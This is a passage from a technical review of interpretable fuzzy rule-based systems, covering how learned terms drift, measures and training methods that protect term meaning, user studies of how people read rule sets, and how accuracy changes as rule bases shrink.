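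Ishibuchi and Nakashima's approach seems better for an auditor as long as the weights are printed next to the rules, since a printed number is easier to notice than a curve that has moved. The effect of a weight is still hard to predict. Klose tried different weights on a classifier with nine rules, in which some regions were tied because "and" took the smaller degree. Lowering weights by as little as 0.01 decided these ties, while much larger changes hardly moved the borders any further.

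### Hüllermeier's case against learned fuzzy rules

All these problems are more likely when a program builds the rules. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, argues that fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models, and often less so. Fuzzy systems got their reputation for clarity when experts wrote them by hand. Those systems usually had only a few inputs and were close to what the experts had in mind. When a program learns the rules, people see only the finished rules, and that reputation no longer applies.

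Hüllermeier argues that an accurate model typically needs many rules, and that even if each rule is clear, their interaction may not be, especially when they are weighted and combined in complicated ways. The program also places the curves to reduce error on a random sample, so a few outliers can shift them, and no word may fit the result. This makes the model hard to present, because showing users all the curves may overwhelm them with technical detail, while showing only words requires words that match the curves. Hüllermeier accepts that size is also a problem for non-fuzzy models, since accurate decision trees often have hundreds of branching points.

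Hüllermeier's example of a hand-written system predicts the colour yield (K/S) of dyed polyester from temperature, time and dye concentration. It has eight rules, such as "if temp is high and conc is low, then K/S is medium". Even hand-written rules like these can be wrong. At a medium temperature, a short time and a high concentration, one rule gives a high yield and another gives a medium one. If time and concentration can each be only low or high, as in the rules, three of the twelve combinations have no rule. But anybody can find these faults by hand in a few minutes and ask the expert about them, which is much harder when a program chose the words. In this respect the example supports Hüllermeier.

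Many fuzzy researchers accept part of the criticism. In *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011), Alonso and Magdalena warn that fuzzy systems are not interpretable in themselves and can become black boxes if their builders impose no constraints. Whether constraints are enough to solve the problem is still disputed.

### Protecting the meaning of terms

The safest constraint is to have an expert fix the partitions before learning starts and let the program choose only the rules. A looser constraint, used by FRULER, lets the program choose the partitions but makes all rules share them. Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues report that across 28 real data sets FRULER produced the most accurate and simplest models, even compared with methods that let each rule define its own terms. This suggests that rules often don't need their own terms. However, sharing only ensures that "high" means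 the same in every rule, and a doctor might still disagree with the range the program chooses for it. FRULER also uses linear formulas in the then-parts, so its outputs are not expressed in words.

When a program tunes existing terms, the builder can limit how far each curve moves. In *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs* (2014), Galende, Gacto and colleagues let each peak move at most halfway towards the original feet of its triangle. For "raised", with feet at 36 and 40 °C and a peak at 38 °C, the peak could move anywhere from 37 to 39 °C. This limit alone would still permit the shift to 37 °C that caused healthy people's temperatures to count as "raised".

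Galende and colleagues combine the limit with an index called GM3M, which compares each tuned curve with the original. The index is the geometric mean of three numbers, which measure how little the peak has moved relative to the limit, how well the curve has kept the proportion between its left and right sides, and how similar the areas under the two curves are. If the peak of "raised" moves to 37.5 °C and the feet stay in place, the three numbers are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, and the index is the cube root of 0.30, or 0.67. If the peak moves to 37 °C, the first number is zero, so the index is zero. When there are several terms, the index uses the worst value of each number.

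The index's usefulness depends on the quality of the original partition. If no expert has defined the terms, Galende and colleagues start with evenly spaced ones. A high score then means that the terms are still close to where the builder put them, which may not be where users would put them.

Their other index, the Rule Meaning Index, tests whether the system's output matches each rule. For each rule, the program creates an input that fully meets all the rule's conditions, runs the whole system on it, and checks how well the output fits the rule's then-part. In the dyeing example, the input for the rule with the medium yield also fully activates the rule with the high yield. The system would probably give an output about halfway between the two, so the rule would score roughly 0.5. When the outputs are numbers, the system's score is the lowest score of any rule. This index can expose contradictions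 that a count of the rules would miss, but a rule that is wrong about dyeing can still score 1 if the system follows it.

*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* suggests comparing fuzzy classifiers, even ones with different partitions, by the number of crisp rules each amounts to. In one example, three fuzzy rules, each with one condition and a different answer, divide the inputs into four regions, two where a single rule fires and two where two rules compete. That makes 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 crisp rules, half the theoretical maximum of 12 for three fuzzy rules. Another system with three rules might need more or fewer, so this number gives some idea of how much the rules interfere with each other, but not of whether the words are well chosen.

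### Training for accuracy and explainability in turn

In February 2026, *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* introduced X-ANFIS, a method that protects the terms during training. Neuro-fuzzy systems are fuzzy systems that a program adjusts in many small steps, much as it would train a neural network. Ordinary training considers only accuracy, and the terms often end up overlapping heavily. One remedy is to add a penalty for overlap to the error and minimise the sum, but then the builder has to decide how much the penalty should count. X-ANFIS instead alternates between the two aims. Each round of training has three steps:

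1. With the curves fixed, the program calculates the best output number for each rule.
2. It adjusts the centres and widths of the curves to reduce the error.
3. It moves the centres again, this time to bring neighbouring terms to a chosen separation.

The third step does not change the widths, because the program could otherwise separate the terms by narrowing them until gaps appear. Training stops when the error on validation data no longer falls.

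The method measures explainability by the separation between neighbouring terms, calculated as

D = √((difference in centres)² + (difference in widths)²),

with every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The target is between 0.4 and 0.5. X-ANFIS also replaces the usual bell curves with Cauchy curves, whose tails fall off more slowly. In a test with 30 rules, training failed when the bell curves started out very narrow, but Cauchy curves of the same starting width gave normal accuracy.

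The main experiment compared the methods on nine data sets, with five rules per model. Accuracy is given as R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that the model explains:

| Data | R², ordinary training | D, ordinary training | R², X-ANFIS | D, X-ANFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
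| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals per day | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Bike rentals per hour | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Superconductivity | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Steel industry energy use | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

X-ANFIS reached the target separation every time, and its R² fell by at most 0.02 on every data set except airfoil noise. Adding a penalty to the error worked much worse, even with 500 penalty weights for each data set. On the power plant data, it reached a separation above 0.25 only when R² fell below 0.8.

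The separation of 0.50 overstates how far apart the terms are, because D also counts differences in width. Two curves with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 have a separation of 0.50, but it would make no sense to call one "raised" and the other "high". Each model has five terms per variable, one for each rule, and their centres must lie between 0 and 1. The average distance between neighbouring centres therefore can't exceed 0.25, so at least half of the reported separation must come from differences in width. Such terms may well fail Klose's test of order, because a wide curve can extend past a narrow neighbour on both sides.

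## Do people read and check short rules better?

Builders of fuzzy systems are often told to use at most seven terms per variable, plus or minus two. The limits mentioned earlier, seven terms in one design guide and nine in TU Delft's course text, both fit this rule of thumb. Builders of crisp rules use it too. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017), for example, cites it as a reason to limit the number of variables in a whole rule base. The number comes from psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. But the people in the experiments Miller reviewed had to judge or remember things they could not look at again, whereas people checking written rules can reread them.

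### What Miller measured

Miller reviewed two kinds of experiment. In the first, people heard one tone at a time from a numbered set and had to give its number. They almost never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more, and they could not reliably tell more than about six apart. The limit was about five levels of loudness, about four levels of saltiness, and ten to fifteen positions of a point on a line. People could distinguish many more things that differed in several ways at once, such as faces.

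In the second kind of experiment, people heard a list once and repeated it. They usually managed about seven digits, but fewer unrelated words. Miller concluded that memory holds a limited number of chunks, or meaningful units, however much each one contains. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which has nine letters but is only three chunks for someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Miller suspected that both kinds of experiment gave numbers near seven only by coincidence.

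Later research lowered the estimated limit of working memory. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put it at about four chunks when people can't silently repeat or group the items. If working memory determined how many terms a variable should have, the usual advice would allow too many.

Neither kind of experiment applies much to terms on a printed page. A reader who forgets the third term can look it up, and seven terms running from "very low" to "very high" are easy to remember as one scale. The reader doesn't have to recognise a temperature by feel, because the thermometer gives a number and the term's curve shows how well the term fits that number. The experiments with tones are more relevant when an expert has to choose a term without a measurement. A doctor judging by eye how pale a patient is probably couldn't use nine grades consistently.

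Memory limits matter more for what a reader has to keep in mind at once. To trace one decision in the hospital example, a reader has to combine the strengths of four rules, and with four variables that can rise to sixteen. This is a reason to limit the number of conditions and the number of rules that fire together, rather than the number of terms. Even so, an auditor can rely less on memory by writing down the intermediate results.

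### How long people take

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and a follow-up by Lage and colleagues directly measured how the size of a rule set affects its readers. Both studies gave online participants rules about the tastes or illnesses of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One set of rules defined "windy" as a time when the alien was coughing or checking the news, and recommended fruit and grains on a windy weekend. The participant learned that it was the weekend and the alien was coughing, and had to decide whether a suggested meal fitted the rules. A dictionary on the screen showed which foods were grains.

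The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of items in each then-part, the number of newly defined concepts like "windy", and how many rules repeated the same condition. The table shows how many seconds each addition cost, counting only correct answers:

| Addition | Narayanan, recipes | Narayanan, medicines | Lage, recipes | Lage, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
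| One more item in the then-parts | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time in every column. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds in Lage and colleagues' experiments, while going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine. In the earlier study, the same increase in rules added between 26 and 30 seconds. Repetition had small effects, which in the follow-up could easily have been due to chance. More rules and longer then-parts had statistically clear effects in only one of the follow-up's two subjects. Lage and colleagues identify that subject as recipes in their text, but in their table of results it appears to be medicines.

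Naming a concept also slowed people down. When the rules repeated "coughing or checking the news" in full instead of defining "windy" once, participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster in the follow-up and 12 to 15 seconds faster in the earlier study. The researchers had expected the opposite. One likely reason is that a definition adds a line, and the reader has to combine two lines to get one answer. This suggests that the hierarchical fuzzy systems described earlier may also be slow to read, because each quantity that one table passes to the next is another new concept.

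The size of the rule set had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from any of these changes. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added rules, most clearly for medicines. For medicines, accuracy rose slightly as they added new concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people concentrate. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so it makes sense that harder rules mainly slowed them down. An auditor with fifty rules to approve by a deadline might keep to the schedule and make more mistakes instead.

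Both studies also left out everyone who failed the practice questions. This removed 148 of 600 people in the first study and left only 367 of 900 in the second. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules reasonably well, and longer rules might cause more errors among everyone else.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the size of the rule set did. Lage and colleagues asked every participant what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact would change that answer. Questions about a change took 9 to 21 seconds longer than questions about what the system would recommend, and people got more of them wrong. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering them correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for the simple predictions. Someone who got 95% of the simple predictions right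 would get about 80% of the questions about changes right. Auditors have to answer such questions whenever a builder proposes an amendment, and these experiments gave no sign that a smaller rule set makes the answers more reliable.

Neither study tested the effect of the number of conditions in a rule. Lage and colleagues lengthened the then-parts because readers could quickly scan the if-parts for the facts they needed. Better evidence on conditions comes from decision trees, in which each path from the top to an answer is a rule and each branching point along it is a condition. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) had 69 people answer 98 questions about such trees. The most important influence was how deep into the tree people had to go to find the answer. This is good evidence that short rules make decisions easier to trace, and it suggests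 that a large rule base may be manageable if each decision depends on only a few conditions.

In an earlier experiment, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested decision tables, trees and rules of different sizes on people with little experience of them (*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*). According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that models beyond a certain size are of little practical use.

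### Layout and order

Participants in Huysmans and colleagues' experiment did best with tables. An experiment by Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, helps explain why. They showed people 18 rules for predicting the risk of an invented disease from eight minerals in the body. Each rule had at most three conditions, such as "calcium is high", and every value was low, medium or high. One group saw the rules as ordinary text. Three other groups saw the same rules with a column for each mineral and the values shown as words, graphical symbols or both.

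In one type of question, people had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched a person with, for example, high calcium. This took just over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with columns, and nearly all the answers were correct with either layout. In the second type, people worked backwards from a prediction, for example to find the most common magnesium value among the rules that predicted a high risk. Columns saved between 7 and 11 seconds on these questions, and the graphical version saved the most. These gains didn't require removing any rules or conditions, so a builder who wants to help auditors should probably try a better layout before giving up any accuracy.

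The best layout still depends on what the reader wants to know. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) describes an experiment in which people did better with structured if-then-else text than with trees or tables when they had to find the conditions for a particular action. In another, people simulating investment strategies did better with trees than with tables.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment also came closest of these studies to testing fuzzy rules, because it used linguistic terms, but "high" was only a label. Participants never saw a membership function or had to deal with a value that was partly "medium" and partly "high". The other experiments in this section didn't test fuzzy terms. The web poll by Alonso, Magdalena and González Rodríguez concerned fuzzy systems, but it collected opinions on how interpretable they were. The experiments therefore can't show whether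 people understand that 38.5 °C is "raised" to degree 0.75 and "high" to degree 0.25, or simply pick the better-fitting word and ignore the other.

Wang compared five programs that learn crisp rules, including a new one called MARS. A condition in MARS can list several values, as in "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon", where most programs would need four separate rules. Wang recruited 70 undergraduates from a machine learning class, 66 of whom passed a screening question. Each student used one model from each program to make two predictions about credit card customers. The sizes below are averages:

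| Program | Conditions | Variables | Students' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 10 | 5 | Among the most accurate, and the fastest |
| BRS | 17 | 8 | Among the most accurate, and slightly slower than MARS |
| SBRL | 15 | 10 | Least accurate, third fastest |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | More than twice as slow as MARS |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | More than twice as slow as MARS |

The students were faster with the three smaller models, but they made the most mistakes with SBRL, which had the second-fewest conditions. SBRL produces a rule list, and Wang suspects that the "else if" between its rules confused the students. This is plausible, given the hidden conditions in such lists. Lage and colleagues also mention an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list.

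Wang's test is only weak evidence that having few conditions helps. Two predictions per model are too few to measure a student's accuracy well, and the models differed in several ways at once. The way conditions are counted also favours MARS, because a condition that lists four states counts as one even though the reader has to check four names.

### Which rules do people believe?

A rule can be easy to apply without being convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their example of an easily applied model that nobody would believe is one that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days.

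Researchers tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. Participants saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that gave the same answer and usually covered about as many cases. For example, the short rule might be that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long one that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores. Participants then chose the rule they found more plausible and rated their preference as weak or strong. The topics were general enough for anyone to understand, but participants couldn't reliably tell whether a given rule was true.

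Fürnkranz and colleagues report the results as a rank correlation, which is positive if people tend to prefer longer rules, negative if they tend to prefer shorter ones and close to zero if length makes no difference:

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after testing people on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
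| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and they preferred longer ones for cities and mushrooms. The first and third correlations were too small to distinguish from zero.

A well-known reasoning error might explain the preference for longer rules. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some people may make this error because they misunderstand "and". A party invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but a rule with two conditions joined by "and" applies only to cases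 that meet both.

Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with extra screening questions, in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Misunderstanding "and" therefore explains at most part of the preference, although there were only ten pairs of mushroom rules, so the result may depend heavily on those particular rules. The high failure rates are also worrying, because a person who misreads "and" can't check even a rule with two conditions.

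Another explanation is that people want a rule to describe things as well as identify them. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" distinguishes elephants from other animals perfectly, but leaves out that they are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Experts may want description even more. They cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred explanations that listed all the facts about a patient and how strongly each one counted for or against the diagnosis.

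Knowledge of the subject may also explain why studies disagree. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more understandable for a labour dataset, a subject they were expected to know, but found smaller models more understandable for prescribing contact lenses, a subject they weren't expected to know. A reader who knows the field may notice what a short rule leaves out. If a doctor complains that a rule ignores blood pressure, the builder should test whether adding it improves the predictions, because the doctor may have found a real gap or may just want a fuller description.

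Plausibility is also a poor guide to errors because people may not consider how many cases support a rule. In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. For example, one rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule made the same prediction only for English-language films from 2010, and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. People tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, but the number of films made no significant difference to their preference.

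With only 55 films, chance could easily change the result by ten points, so the extra percentage point means nothing here. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit the training data better, so an auditor who judges rules by their percentages will tend to approve the ones most likely to reflect chance patterns. Printing the number of cases beside each rule doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this.

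### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model well notice when it is wrong, using four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results, much like the then-part of a Takagi-Sugeno rule. The formula had two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Half of each group saw the weights, while the other half saw only the predicted price.

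All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two formulas gave the same rounded price for all the ordinary apartments, so any differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict for ten ordinary apartments. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than even the people who saw no weights. Seeing the formula therefore helped people predict the model's output only when the model was small, which supports using few variables.

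People predicted the model better when they saw the small, visible formula, but they did not make better use of its predictions. After seeing the model's prediction, participants gave their own estimate of the price. On average, these estimates were as far from the model's price with the small, visible formula as with the large, hidden one. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants in every group, so they would have done better to copy it.

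The last two apartments were unusual. Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how many bathrooms a home of that size would normally have. They therefore gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screen. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and more typical American prices.

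For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the people who saw the weights also made worse estimates than those who didn't. The people with no model did best. A bad prediction seems to influence people's judgement even when they have the information to reject it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they knew anything about the model, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. These results suggest two easy ways to improve audits. The auditor can write down the expected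 answer for each test case before looking at the rules, and the software can flag unusual combinations of inputs.

Visible rules may not distract people the way visible weights did. A rule can cover an unusual combination, such as "if there is one bedroom and there are three bathrooms, then check the price", but a formula that adds up separate amounts cannot. If the builder forgot to write such a rule, though, a reader would have to notice that it was missing, much as the participants had to notice the odd apartment. The participants were also members of the public, and a property valuer might have spotted the problem at once.

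Detailed explanations can also lead people to rely on a system too heavily. In a study of systems that help doctors reach decisions (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015, cited by Lage and colleagues), very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust. A hospital that judges explanations by how much its staff trust them would therefore choose the more detailed ones, even if they make staff less likely to question a wrong answer.

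The most direct test for auditing would be to plant mistakes in rule bases of different sizes and count how many of them people find, but none of these experiments did this. The closest was the overpriced-apartment experiment, which tested whether people corrected a wrong answer rather than whether they found the fault that caused it. The 2025 and 2026 work on rule bases described earlier didn't test this either. Siala and colleagues timed a solver, Ordyniak and colleagues proved how hard explanations are to compute, and the X-ANFIS experiments measured the separation between curves. It is still uncertain how many more faults an auditor would find in twenty short rules than in a hundred long ones.

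## How much accuracy is lost with fewer and shorter rules?

Experiments with readers leave the benefits of small rule bases uncertain, but the loss in accuracy is easier to measure. Researchers build rule bases of different sizes from the same data and compare their error rates on cases not used to build them. In a widely used 2007 study, error rates for rule bases with three to seven rules were at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for those with up to 32. Newer programs gain more accuracy from extra rules, roughly two to five points, but often need more than a hundred rules to achieve it.

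### The accuracy-complexity front

In *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*, Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007) scored each rule base on the number of training cases it classified correctly, which should be as high as possible, and on its number of rules and total number of conditions, which should both be as low as possible. No rule base is best on all three measures, so a program has to keep several of them.

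Suppose four rule bases classify the same 100 training cases. One has two rules and gets 80 cases right, one has five rules and gets 88, one has six rules and gets 86, and one has twelve rules and gets 91. There is no reason to choose the one with six rules, because the one with five is both smaller and more accurate. The other three make up the accuracy-complexity front, where any gain in accuracy requires more rules.

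Counting conditions as well as rules keeps more rule bases on the front, because two with the same number of rules can differ in rule length. In one run on diabetes data, the simplest rule base with two rules had one condition in total and a training error of 26.9%, while the most complex had six conditions and an error of 19.6%.

The older approach combines the scores into one number, such as

score = w₁ × correct training cases − w₂ × rules.

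The two weights determine how much an extra rule must improve accuracy on the training cases to be worth adding. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 10, the rule must increase the number of correctly classified cases by more than ten. Each run produces a single rule base, so the builder has to change the weights and run the program again to get one of a different size.

### How the evolutionary search works

Ishibuchi and Nojima's program writes each rule as a string with one symbol per variable. The symbol 0 means "don't care", so the rule ignores that variable. The 14 other symbols stand for terms from four partitions of the same range, which have two, three, four and five terms. With six variables, the string 0102d0 has three conditions and means "if variable 2 is small and variable 4 is large and variable 5 is medium large". Here "small" and "large" belong to the partition with two terms, and "medium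 large" belongs to the one with five. A rule base is several such strings joined end to end.

The string doesn't include the then-part, because the program works that out from the training data. For each class, the program adds up the degrees to which the cases in that class meet the if-part, then divides the sum by the total for all cases. The rule assigns the class with the largest share. Its weight is that share minus the sum of the other shares, so a rule with shares of 0.84 and 0.16 has a weight of 0.68. The program deletes any rule whose weight isn't above zero. As in the hospital's weighted example, the rule with the highest weighted strength determines the class. A case counts as an error if no rule covers it or if rules for different classes tie.

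With eight variables there are 15⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible if-parts for a single rule, so the program can't try every rule base. It uses an evolutionary search instead, which repeatedly combines and alters the best rule bases found so far:

1. The program creates 200 rule bases with 20 rules each. To make a rule, it picks a random training case, chooses terms that fit that case, and then replaces most of them with "don't care". With eight variables, this leaves 1.6 conditions per rule on average.
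2. It ranks the rule bases. Those that no other rule base beats get rank 1. The program sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that are now unbeaten, and continues until every rule base has a rank. Within a rank, it prefers rule bases whose scores are far from their neighbours' scores, which spreads the search along the whole front.
3. It draws two rule bases at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way. In crossover, the new rule base inherits a random number of rules from each parent, up to 40 in total. The program then changes about one term per rule at random.
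4. For about half of the new rule bases, it also replaces the worst fifth of the rules, meaning those that classify the fewest training cases correctly. It builds some of the replacements from cases that the rule base got wrong.
5. Once it has 200 new rule bases, it pools them with the 200 old ones, ranks all 400 and keeps the best 200.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for 5,000 rounds, examining a million rule bases in total. The rule bases that are unbeaten at the end form the front.

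This front contains only the best rule bases that the program found. When Ishibuchi and Nojima ran the search on the diabetes data for 20,000 and 50,000 rounds, training errors fell further. The search also has trouble finding accurate large rule bases. On data about types of glass, the most accurate rule base on the front had an average training error of 25.1%, whereas a search with a single combined score reached 17.8%. Konishi, Masuyama and Nojima say in *A Study on Two-Stage Multi-objective Fuzzy Genetics-based Machine Learning* that this family of searches is strongly biased towards low complexity. A front that misses the best large rule bases understates how much accuracy is lost by choosing a small one. The method is still in use, and Osaka Metropolitan University lists a February 2026 paper that applies it to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

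A related method, evolutionary rule selection, starts from a fixed list of candidate rules and searches only for the best subset. A list of 100 candidates has about 10³⁰ subsets, while building up to 40 rules from scratch for ten variables allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ combinations. The smaller search is easier, but it can't find a good rule that isn't on the list. Scoring the candidates one by one and keeping the top few also isn't enough. Rey, Galende and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-objective based FRBSs for trade-off improvement in Accuracy and Interpretability*, added a score for each rule's relevance and tested the method on nine data sets. Rules with low relevance mattered for a good balance between accuracy and interpretability, and the search sometimes had to remove rules with high relevance. This makes sense if rules overlap, because a rule with high relevance may repeat what others cover,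 while one with low relevance may be the only rule for a few unusual cases.

### From thirty rules to one

Ishibuchi and Nojima tested their program on six standard data sets. They split each data set into ten parts, built a rule base from nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part once. They ran the whole procedure ten times with new splits, so each average covers 100 rule bases.

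The most useful results for comparing sizes come from the runs with a combined score. The table shows the average number of rules and the test error when each rule costs as much as 0.001, 1, 10 or 100 correct training answers:

| Data | Price 0.001 | Price 1 | Price 10 | Price 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (683 cases, 2 classes) | 22.8 rules, 3.87% | 3.4 rules, 3.83% | 2.0 rules, 4.03% | 2.0 rules, 4.14% |
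| Diabetes (768 cases, 2 classes) | 31.5 rules, 24.86% | 6.6 rules, 25.03% | 2.1 rules, 25.50% | 1.0 rules, 34.97% |
| Glass (214 cases, 6 classes) | 28.3 rules, 37.03% | 7.1 rules, 38.52% | 3.0 rules, 42.93% | 1.0 rules, 73.66% |
| Heart disease (297 cases, 5 classes) | 28.4 rules, 46.06% | 7.3 rules, 46.10% | 1.0 rules, 46.48% | 1.0 rules, 46.25% |
| Sonar (208 cases, 2 classes) | 30.2 rules, 24.84% | 5.4 rules, 23.58% | 2.0 rules, 29.59% | 1.0 rules, 47.41% |
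| Wine (178 cases, 3 classes) | 4.8 rules, 7.02% | 3.5 rules, 7.99% | 3.0 rules, 8.71% | 1.0 rules, 61.01% |

For breast cancer, going from about 23 rules to two meant about one extra mistake in 683 patients. For diabetes, going from about 32 rules to two meant about five extra mistakes in 768. That loss of accuracy seems very small for rule bases that an auditor could read in a minute. The loss was much larger for glass and sonar, where the smallest useful rule bases got about 13 more cases wrong out of 214 and ten more out of 208. Most of that loss came from the final cuts in the number of rules. The sonar error was slightly lower with about five rules than with 30.

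Accuracy falls on the glass data partly because each rule assigns samples to only one class. Three rules can cover at most three of the six types of glass, so the system misclassifies every sample of the other types. A rule base needs at least as many rules as there are classes that matter. Even the larger fuzzy system, with 28 rules, did poorly on this data. Its error was five to ten percentage points higher than those of six versions of C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, which ranged from 27.3% to 32.2% in an earlier study.

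A system with one rule gives every case the same answer, so its error is roughly the share of cases outside the most common class. For diabetes, adding a second rule reduced the training error from 34.90% to about 22%. The second rule got about 88 more training cases right, which justified keeping it at a penalty of 10 but not at 100. For breast cancer, the second rule was worth keeping even at a penalty of 100.

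The heart disease results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost with fewer and shorter rules. One rule does about as well as 28, but the larger rule base had learned almost nothing useful. Always guessing the most common class gives a training error of 46.13%, and none of the four rule bases does noticeably better than that on new patients. C4.5 didn't either, with errors between 46.3% and 47.9%.

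People also have to learn more before reading these systems than the number of rules suggests. Each variable has 14 overlapping terms, including four different versions of "small", one from each partition, so "small" could refer to different ranges in two rules. Reducing the number of terms per variable has its own drawback.

### Why extra rules help less on new cases

Allowing more rules can never raise the lowest possible training error. If the strongest rule decides, adding a second copy of an existing rule changes no answers, so the best rule base with 21 rules must be at least as good on the training data as the best one with 20. Nothing guarantees this for new cases. The table compares the rule bases at a price of 10 with those at a price of 0.001:

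| Data | Training error, small | Training error, large | Fall in training error | Fall in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.67% | 1.01% | 1.66 points | 0.16 points |
| Diabetes | 22.12% | 17.86% | 4.26 points | 0.64 points |
| Glass | 35.19% | 17.91% | 17.28 points | 5.90 points |
| Heart disease | 45.95% | 26.02% | 19.93 points | 0.42 points |
| Sonar | 18.02% | 3.75% | 14.27 points | 4.75 points |
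| Wine | 1.60% | 0.00% | 1.60 points | 1.69 points |

For heart disease, the 27 extra rules raised the number of training patients classified correctly by about 53 out of 267, but made almost no difference to accuracy on new patients. This is overfitting, which means the rules matched chance patterns in the training data. Among a few hundred patients, some combination of age, blood pressure and cholesterol will always match three or four people who happen to have the same diagnosis. A rule that must classify ten patients correctly is much less likely to fit by chance.

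Extra rules sometimes make a system less accurate on new data. Ishibuchi and Nojima divided the diabetes data into halves and built a front of rule bases from one half. The rule base with two rules had a training error of 18.4% and a test error of 26.5%. Larger rule bases had lower training errors but somewhat higher test errors. The longer searches, with 20,000 and 50,000 rounds, reduced training errors further without consistently reducing test errors.

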